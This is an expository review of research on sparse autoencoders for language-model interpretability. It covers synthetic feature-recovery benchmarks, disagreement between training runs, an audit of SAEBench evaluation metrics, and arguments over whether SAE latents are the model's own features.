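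Linearity may be only approximately true. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs as covering curved surfaces with flat patches. If activations lie on curved surfaces, an SAE's directions could be a useful approximation without each corresponding to something the model represents separately. The classical theorems also assume an exact fit, but SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. In the paper's tests on Pythia-160M, a standard SAE with 40 active latents had a large average squared error, 0.166, on activations scaled to length 1.

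## Do sparse autoencoders recover known features, and do they find the same ones twice?

When researchers plant known features in artificial activations, most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover only some of them. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can still check whether two SAEs trained on it learn the same latents. They often don't, and two runs that differ only in their random seed may share less than half of their latents.

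### Known features in a crowded space

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations as sparse sums of 3,200 random directions, which served as the true features, in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was active independently of the others, with a strength of around 1, and an average input had 20 active features. They gave every SAE the right number of latents and the right L0, which nobody could do for a language model. They measured recovery by finding each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent's direction, apparently counting a similarity above 0.8 as a match.

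They tested four types of SAE. TopK keeps the K largest activations on each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so the number kept can vary between inputs. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone, then from progressively larger sets that include them, which pushes general features into the first latents.

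When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none (3 out of 3,200 for BatchTopK), although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When the features differed widely in frequency, as they probably do in language, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Explaining most of the variance is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has recovered the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because a fixed limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

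The low figures in the second test come largely from rare features. The most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 316,000, and half of all features were active on fewer than one input in 2,000. The SAEs recovered almost only common features. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, the 9% would account for about 59% of all feature activations, and TopK's 43% would account for almost 99%. An SAE like this could describe most of the features active on a typical input, but it would be little help in finding a rare one.

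The space is also so crowded that finding the active features is hard even for someone who knows all the directions. Suppose an encoder measures how far an activation points along each true direction. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with each other, so 20 active features of strength 1 add noise of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to every reading. About 40 inactive features would then give a reading above 1, the typical reading for an active feature.

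A more realistic test would not necessarily be harder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it would be, because real features are correlated, but real activations also have many more dimensions, which reduces the noise. However, TopK's near-perfect result with equal frequencies shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other types failed in that setting because of their design or training.

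### A larger test with related features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a less crowded test whose features are related to one another. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. The same calculation as before gives noise of about 0.21, and on most inputs no inactive feature would look as strong as a typical active one.

The benchmark generates each activation as follows:

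1. Draw which features are active, with frequencies that fall from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and with some random correlations between features.
2. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees with up to three levels below the root. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at once.
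3. Draw the strengths, and scale each child's strength by its parent's.
4. Add up the directions of the active features, multiplied by their strengths, and add a fixed offset.

The hierarchy makes feature absorption possible. The feature directions also overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations, using five seeds for each setting. They deliberately used fewer latents than planted features, because they believe SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. At most a quarter of the planted features can therefore have their own latent. Chanin (2026) assumes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that these SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

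The main score measures how well a latent's firing matches the presence of the true feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, at about 0.88, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had somewhat lower scores that were close to each other. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, so no setting gave a nearly perfect F1.

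For comparison, linear classifiers trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.97. SAEs don't get these labels, so the comparison favors the classifiers, but it shows that a linear function of the activations is enough to detect these features. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the SAEs' lower scores.

An SAE can also reconstruct its input better while recovering features less well. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting what each one explains before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction of the five types but poor F1 and a poor MCC, which here is the average cosine similarity between matched latents and features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their F1 and MCC fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso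 conclude that the more powerful encoder exploits accidental overlaps between features.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types of SAE on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. They measured recovery by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which averages each direction's similarity to its nearest counterpart.

| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | MMCS, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | MMCS, L0 = 100 |
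|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka SAEs are last here but first in the benchmark's own paper, which didn't test TopK. The two sets of SAEs were probably not comparable. With 4,096 latents, an average of 0.83 over all 16,384 features would be impossible, because a latent can't point close to four nearly perpendicular directions at once. Korznikov and colleagues must have used more latents or averaged over the latents instead of the features. Training details may matter too, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many Matryoshka latents almost never fired at low L0 and changed the training loss to reduce this. The benchmark doesn't establish which type recovers features best until someone trains all the types in the same way and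 applies both scores.

### Do planted features resemble real ones?

Both tests assume that activations are sums of fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see this as a strength because it gives SAEs the best possible conditions. They argue that an SAE that fails when its central assumption is true is unlikely to work on a language model. They also use the result to dispute the claim that SAEs fail because language models aren't linear enough.

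The argument works only if the rest of the test is no harder than a real model, and nobody knows whether that's true. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has, how much the features overlap, or how strongly they are correlated. They matched the lengths of the test's activations to those in a layer of Pythia-160M, and they estimate that the overlap is similar to what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but the billion is a guess. A real model might have fewer features, or its features might be arranged so that the ones that occur together interfere less.

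SAEs trained on language models show several of the same patterns as those trained on the benchmark, which is some indirect evidence that the benchmark is realistic. For example, Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well but reconstruct poorly, and classifiers trained on labels beat SAEs. However, the benchmark's designers already knew these patterns, and different underlying structures could produce them.

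Success on planted data is weaker evidence than failure about how an SAE will behave on a language model. An SAE that recovers 99.9% of independent, equally common features might still absorb or merge features in a language model. For now, these tests are most useful for comparing SAE types and finding the conditions under which SAEs fail.

### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

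Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, as the MCC does, to maximize their average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's directions, which determine when a latent fires, and once with the decoder's, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the share was 30%.

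Agreement between SAEs fell when they had more latents or more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activations than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2, but with ReLU SAEs that had fewer latents.

One charitable explanation is that each SAE learns only some of the model's true features, so two SAEs could learn different ones if the model has far more features than an SAE has latents. Many of the unshared latents do have clear meanings. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart in the other SAE fired on something unrelated.

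Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If each SAE's latents were a random sample from a moderately long list of features, with every latent having an independent 42% chance of a match in each of the others, only about 1% would have remained unmatched. So some latents are much easier to find again than others, and many appear in only one run. These could still be true features if the model has an enormous number of rare ones, and the latents that fired least often were the most likely to be missing from every other run. They could also be arbitrary ways of dividing up the same activations.

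*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering the true features. This is right if the claim is that an SAE finds *the* features of a model. The weaker claim that most of an SAE's latents are true features could hold even if runs disagreed a lot, but it would need other evidence.

### Does more data help?

Training SAEs on more data makes them more alike, but improves most of their scores much less. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They matched latents by their encoder and decoder directions, as Paulo and Belrose had done. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% at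 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAE, and their latents detected concepts about as well. Two SAEs can therefore perform similarly on standard tests while sharing almost no latents.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features as the data grow, under four assumptions. The SAEs must be trained on the same objective, the samples must represent the same distribution, training must approach an optimal solution, and all optimal solutions must share the same features. Without the last assumption, more data could leave the SAEs as different as before, just as more images can't help distinguish between two programs that produce the same images.

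More data alone also seems unlikely to make SAEs fully agree in practice. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times the largest number used in this study, and still found only 42% agreement on a small model. The two studies used different models and settings, so their results can't be combined into a single curve. A match with the 500-million-token SAE shows only that two SAEs agree, since that SAE may itself be wrong.

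### Dictionaries of different sizes

Changing the number of latents in an SAE also changes the features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be divided into simpler ones).

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs, a procedure they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the added latent duplicates it. In that case, they could replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE with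 the new one.

In GPT-2, adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction if the latent's cosine similarity with every latent already there was below about 0.7, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Many of the larger SAE's other latents were more specific versions of latents in the smaller SAE, and some resembled several of them at once.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this last case with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, with two active for each picture. An SAE with nine latents can give every combination its own latent, such as "blue square", so only one is active. The larger SAE is sparser, but its latents are less basic.

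To look for latents in real SAEs that combine several features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts often resembled latents in smaller SAEs, and Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of larger SAEs are often not atomic.

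The evidence that smaller SAEs miss information is convincing. The conclusion that SAE features are not atomic is less certain, because a model could use a direction for Einstein as a unit even if that direction can be sensibly decomposed into parts such as scientists and Germany. The result still counts against the hope that training ever larger SAEs will produce one definitive list of features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical features exist, and they advise trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

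### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

In the second part of their study, Korznikov and colleagues asked how much an SAE's scores on real activations depend on learning the right features. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three versions in which some parts were random:

- In the *frozen decoder* version, the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use them.
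- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- In the *frozen encoder* version, the encoder's directions are random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds for firing.

The table gives average results over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how accurately a single latent, chosen using labels, detects a concept such as the language of a text; guessing would score about 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change the model's answer about one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing its answers about other facts on the same subject.

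| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also asked a language model to describe latents, then predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones, and that standard scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

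"Match" is too strong a word, because the paper's summary compares the trained SAE with whichever partly random version did best on each score, and no single version did as well as the trained SAE on every score. In the paper's statistical tests, the fully trained SAE did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three seeds per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

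The versions are also only partly random. Probing and the test of descriptions depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Both frozen-decoder versions have a trained encoder, so their good results on these tests could mean that the encoder learned real features. The frozen encoder is a better control here, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on the test of descriptions. Still, with tens of thousands of random directions, some will detect a given concept by luck, just as some of the 1,000 codes in an untrained image network happened to follow particular factors.

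The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a lot about directions. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and g a true feature perpendicular to it. The latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6g, which still satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent. That rules out a close match, but a latent can still have a large component along the feature. When they required a cosine of at least 0.95 with the starting direction, which limits the component along g to about 0.31, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68.

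These experiments show that an SAE can score highly with directions that are mostly random, so a high score doesn't prove that the directions are right. They don't show that fully trained SAEs have the wrong directions, and Korznikov and colleagues similarly call their findings a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. But they also claim that TopK's success on planted features was an artefact of the simple test, because partly random TopK SAEs score nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. By their own argument, those scores don't measure recovery, so they can't show that TopK fails to recover features in that model.

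The experiments suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds may disagree partly because their latents stay close to their random starting directions. In one JumpReLU SAE, most latents were still close to those directions after 10% of training, when the explained variance had almost stopped rising. If two latents from different runs started in perpendicular directions r and r′ and moved towards the same feature g, reaching 0.8r + 0.6g and 0.8r′ + 0.6g, their cosine similarity would be only 0.36. Paulo and Belrose would count them as different, although both had learned something about g. Longer training would make the latents more alike if it moved them further from their starting directions, which fits the finding that agreement rises with training time. Nobody has shown that this explains much of the disagreement between fully trained SAEs.

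### When disagreement is harmless and agreement misleading

Some disagreement between runs may be only a different choice of axes. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular latents and another has the latents

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

in the coordinates of the first three. The new latents are also perpendicular and span the same three-dimensional space, but no latent in one SAE has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other. With a cutoff of 0.7, the two SAEs have nothing in common.

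According to the summary by Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in trained SAEs. Latents that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they clustered in low-dimensional subspaces that recurred from run to run. The low dimension matters because a dictionary with 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions will normally span the whole space even if its directions are random, so two runs would trivially agree on the full span.

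Whether this kind of instability matters depends on how a researcher uses the latents. Removing a whole subspace from a model's activations gives the same result whichever axes the SAE learned, but naming the latents, counting them or steering a model with one of them gives a different result after retraining. The claim that individual latents are the model's true features also depends on the particular axes, so a stable subspace isn't enough to support it, just as recovering position and hue up to a rotation isn't enough to separate them.

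Agreement between runs can also be misleading, because they can all learn the same absorbed latents, such as "A alone" and "A with B" in the earlier example.

With a cutoff of 0.7, an SAE with the true features and an SAE with the absorbed ones could even count as sharing both latents. The "A alone" latent has the same decoder direction as A, and its encoder direction, which measures A minus B, has a cosine of 0.71 with A's. The "A with B" latent has the same encoder direction as B, and its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.71 with B's.

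SAEs can also learn similar features because they were trained with the same settings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helps explain why another study found similar latents in SAEs for neighbouring layers.

The more repeatable type of SAE isn't necessarily the more accurate one, either. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds agreed more than TopK SAEs did. But ReLU SAEs did poorly on every measure when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested them on a version of SynthSAEBench with a deeper hierarchy, and TopK SAEs had the best recovery in both of Korznikov and colleagues' tests with planted features.

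## Do the measures of sparse autoencoder quality agree?

Measures of sparse autoencoder (SAE) quality agree moderately when the SAEs being compared are very different, but hardly at all when they are similar. All of the measures are indirect, because nobody knows a language model's true features and so researchers can't compare an SAE's latents with them. Researchers instead test for abilities that an SAE with the right features should have.

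For several years the usual test of an SAE was how well it reconstructs activations at a given L0. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct them all perfectly at an L0 of 1, without explaining anything. They therefore assembled eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. SAEBench became the standard test suite. In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author, audited six of its measures, including one its developers added after publication.

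### What the measures test

The six audited measures are:

- Sparse probing tests whether one latent, or a few, can detect a labelled concept such as the language of a text. The researcher picks the latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a linear classifier on them, and reports its accuracy over 35 tasks.
- The sae-probes measure is a larger version with 113 tasks and more careful training of the classifiers.
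- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has seen only male professors and female nurses, and so relies partly on gender to tell the professions apart. The researcher sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much the classifier improves on balanced data.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. The researcher zeroes the latents that matter most for one class. The score is the fall in that classifier's accuracy minus the average fall for the others.
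- In automated interpretation, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will.
- RAVEL tests causal editing. It averages a score for changing a target fact, such as the country Paris is in, and a score for leaving other facts about the same subject alone.

The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the researcher achieves. If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time before the change and 74% after it, and an unbiased classifier is right 95% of the time, the score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 0.4.

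An automated interpretation score of 0.8 is much closer to the score of an uninformative description than it looks. The test set for each latent contains 14 passages, ten of them random. Since most latents rarely fire, a judge who always predicted "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time.

Chanin left out SAEBench's absorption measure, because it diagnoses a single failure, and its unlearning measure, because it needs chat models. The unlearning measure tests whether forcing some latents to negative values removes a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while leaving its other knowledge intact. Chanin used reconstruction as a reference.

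### Disagreement that is no fault

Some of these measures ought to disagree, because they test different properties. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at typical values of L0, but reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs reconstructed activations worst, but large ones with an L0 above 200 did best at detecting concepts with a single latent. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretation, but made absorption worse and, for most types of SAE, lowered SCR.

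Karvonen and colleagues conclude that combining the measures into a single score would require arbitrary weights. MIG and Modularity disagree about the combined code and the copied codes for a similar reason. The results also depend on the language model. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on SCR in Gemma-2-2B but not in the smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less well.

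Disagreement is more worrying when a measure contradicts itself, which is what the audit looked for.

### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin scored a public SAE with about 65,000 latents five times on each measure, changing only the random seed of the scoring procedure. The relative variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the average. The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs, each scored once, that would be reliable at the 95% level. This difference is about 3.9 standard deviations.

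| Measure | Average score | Relative variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

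TPP is even noisier when the researcher zeroes only ten latents. Its average is then 0.025 and its relative variation 39%, so two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04, more than the score itself. Scoring each SAE three times and averaging helps, since it lowers the threshold from 3.9 to about 2.3 standard deviations. (Chanin gives 1.6, but the accompanying formula yields 2.3.)

RAVEL's low variation is partly a result of averaging. Its two components varied by 2.8% and 2.5%, and if they had varied independently, their average would have varied by almost 2%. The average varied by only 0.2%, which means the components moved in opposite directions. Runs that changed the target fact more successfully also disturbed the other facts more.

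A repeatable score can also fail to measure the decoder, which is half of the SAE. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE among its latents, both probing measures and automated interpretation changed by no more than their noise, because they depend only on when latents fire. The shuffle cut RAVEL's combined score from 0.70 to 0.29 and reduced SCR and TPP to about zero.

### Scores that fall during training

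Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 50 or 100 active latents, and scored them repeatedly over 1.5 billion tokens of training. Reconstruction, both probing measures, automated interpretation and RAVEL's combined score improved during training, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were zeroed. SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs even when only ten were zeroed, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, which are large changes for a score that was only 0.174 on the public SAE.

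Chanin treats the falling scores as evidence against the measures, because at face value they would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, which is clearly wrong. The scores don't quite show that, because the trends exclude the first 100 million tokens, when an SAE learns most. An SAE with random weights scored about zero on both measures when ten latents were zeroed.

A score can fall during training and still be correct. If absorption increases, a measure of how cleanly latents isolate concepts could correctly fall while reconstruction improves. To find out whether a measure is wrong, researchers need SAEs whose quality they already know.

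### Scores against known quality

SynthSAEBench provides such SAEs. Its artificial activations are sums of planted features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them, covering five types and seven values of L0, and computed the MCC, which compares directions, and F1, which compares when latents and features are active. Chanin then rebuilt sparse probing, SCR and TPP with planted features as the concepts. A probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is active, for example. The test couldn't include automated interpretation, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

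The table gives rank correlations across the 35 SAEs, for features common enough that the SAEs should have learned them.

| Measure | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
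| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing follows the MCC fairly well, but with 16 latents it can't separate good SAEs from better ones, because its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. F1 and the MCC also sometimes conflict, since raising L0 usually lowers F1 but leaves the MCC unchanged or slightly higher. So even when the features are known, the best SAE depends on whether the researcher cares more about finding the features' directions or detecting when they fire.

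TPP with ten latents is uncorrelated with the MCC and has a strong negative correlation with F1. Its correlation with the MCC rises to +0.42 when the concepts are features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, which suggests that TPP is sensitive to mixing between features.

An SAE with perfect features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones, even when only ten latents were zeroed. This is probably because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the unwanted feature, so the other nine that the researcher removes represent other features, some of which may help with the task. Removing 500 of 4,096 latents would do much more of this damage, especially to a good SAE, which would explain the negative correlations.

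Chanin also tried three altered versions of the synthetic data, on which SCR's correlation with the MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. The audit treats this range as too wide to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each altered version had only five trained SAEs, and correlations based on five points can easily differ that much by chance.

### Should researchers drop TPP and SCR?

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR. The evidence against TPP is strong. It is noisy when researchers zero few latents, falls during training when they zero many, and fails to track known quality at its usual setting. The case against SCR is weaker. With ten latents, it tracked the MCC and F1 about as well as single-latent probing did, and most of its failures occurred with 50 or more. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 for their main results and warned that the differences between SAE types break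 down at 500. But the fall in SCR for BatchTopK SAEs at 10 and 20 latents remains unexplained.

The rest of the SAEBench team does not seem to have published a reply. SAEBench acknowledges that the small number of labelled concepts makes some measures noisy, and it advises testing every new method at several values of L0 so that a lucky result at one value doesn't decide the comparison.

It also reports that TPP, awkwardly, gave higher scores to SAEs trained on a randomly initialised language model than to SAEs trained on the finished one. Karvonen and colleagues reply that TPP measures changes in accuracy within one model, and that classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy. This is a fair reason not to compare the two scores, but it doesn't obviously explain the result. Accuracy that starts lower has less room to fall, which would tend to lower the random model's scores,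 although a less certain classifier may also be easier to disturb.

### Rankings of similar SAEs

Chanin tested whether the measures favour the same SAEs by averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of measures. The average counts each setting (such as SCR with 10 or 20 latents) as a separate measure and leaves out the noisiest. It was +0.44 for the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but +0.08 for four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested sizes they had to reconstruct from at each training step. In the second group, the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten was −0.4.

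Both averages are rough because each comes from rankings of only four SAEs. The audit has better evidence about the similar SAEs, because Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and could separate differences between variants from differences between seeds and checkpoints. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants clearly beyond chance. Three measure reconstruction, and one is the share of latents that ever fire. The others are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score.

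We can be more confident that few measures pass than that these particular seven do. The audit's estimate of chance treats all nine checkpoints of a training run as independent, though they share a seed. If we compare the averages of whole runs instead, RAVEL fails, because its differences between variants are about 2.9 times what its differences between seeds would produce, and the usual 5% standard requires a ratio of about 4.1. Both versions of sae-probes still pass, and so does TPP with two latents.

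The variants may be equally good in most respects, in which case the measures are right not to separate them. Someone choosing between such SAEs still has the same practical problem, because one variant will usually score highest in a single run anyway. With SCR at ten latents, a different variant scored highest on each of the three seeds.

Agreement among disentanglement metrics also depended on the data and on which models researchers compared. But those metrics scored models against known factors and gave stable rankings when there were enough labels, so researchers could trace the disagreement to formulas and tables. The SAE measures are noisier and harder to interpret. If no single latent detects a profession, the SAE may have missed a feature that the language model has, or the language model may not have a single feature for that profession.

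### Separate by correlation, entangled when steered

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, came closer to the older setting by using text with known concepts. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with a chosen voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). These four concepts have 11 possible values in total. They trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for up to 382,884 of these sentences, and varied how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training text.

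The latents looked well separated on correlational measures. DCI disentanglement was high, so most latents that helped predict the concepts were related to only one. Completeness was low, and classifiers needed about ten latents per concept before adding more made little difference. The SAEs therefore resembled the copied codes, with many single-concept latents for each concept. The MCC, which credits only one latent per concept value, was well below 1, and for most methods it fell further once the correlation between concepts exceeded 0.5.

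Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept without changing the others. For each value, such as positive sentiment, they chose the latent with the greatest estimated effect on a classifier at the model's last layer. They set this latent to five times its highest normal activation and recorded how the classifiers' log-odds changed for all the concepts. Their selectivity score is

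(change in the intended value) / (sum of changes in the values of other concepts)

with every change counted as positive. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of 12 combinations of SAE type, language model and training correlation. At 0.3, the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine values, so a typical side effect was roughly 40% as large as the intended one. A few latents were much more selective, but high DCI disentanglement had given no warning that most would not be. Stronger correlations in the training text made little difference.

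The size of the side effects may not carry over to weaker interventions, because five times the highest normal activation is a large change. The classifiers were also trained on ordinary sentences, where they could tell the concepts apart almost perfectly, and they may be less accurate on activations that no sentence would produce.

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once. The combined effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1. They conclude that the latents act on separate subspaces even though each one affects several concepts. Additivity makes the side effects predictable, but it doesn't establish that the subspaces are separate. If the later layers respond almost linearly to the change, the effects of any two directions will add up, even if the directions overlap heavily.

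## What may be claimed about the features a sparse autoencoder finds?

Researchers agree that a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations from a few active latents, and that many latents respond to recognisable concepts, but they disagree about whether the latents are the features the network itself uses. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's vectors, from features of the model, which the network uses in its computations. It argues that methods that study each layer in isolation, such as SAEs, are likely to find features of the activations.

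### The sceptical argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. An SAE's training objective depends only on activations, and not on what the network does with them.
2. Several dictionaries can fit the activations about equally well.
3. Among these, the objective favours the sparser dictionary, which need not be the one the network uses.
4. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the latents are true features.

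Training an ordinary SAE depends only on activations. The loss compares x with its reconstruction and penalises activity, but has no term for the layers that read x, so the SAE can miss directions those layers use. In an example from Apollo Research, ten neurons together approximate the square of a number, and the next layer reads the one direction in their ten-dimensional space that gives the square. The activations don't distinguish that direction from others, so an SAE will probably learn different ones.

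Activations can also contain patterns that the network does not use. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical language model trained on text without Wikipedia, and an SAE trained on text that includes it. The SAE may learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format because the format is common in its data, although nothing in the language model's training would have led it to reserve a direction for that format.

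Some methods related to the SAE use more information. Transcoders, for example, learn from both the input and the output of part of a network. Even this may not be enough to identify the features the network uses. Suppose the activations lie on a curve in a plane, and part of the network only rotates the plane. A reader of Apollo Research's post pointed out that a transcoder could learn a latent for each segment of the curve even though the network makes no use of the curve, and Apollo Research agreed.

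In practice, several dictionaries also fit about equally well, since SAEs with similar scores can share few latents. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that reconstruction error alone can't distinguish an autoencoder's codes from any invertible transformation of them. But a sparsity penalty and a linear decoder exclude most of these transformations, and under some conditions only one dictionary remains. This doesn't answer the sceptic, because in some settings the absorbed dictionary is unique and still wrong.

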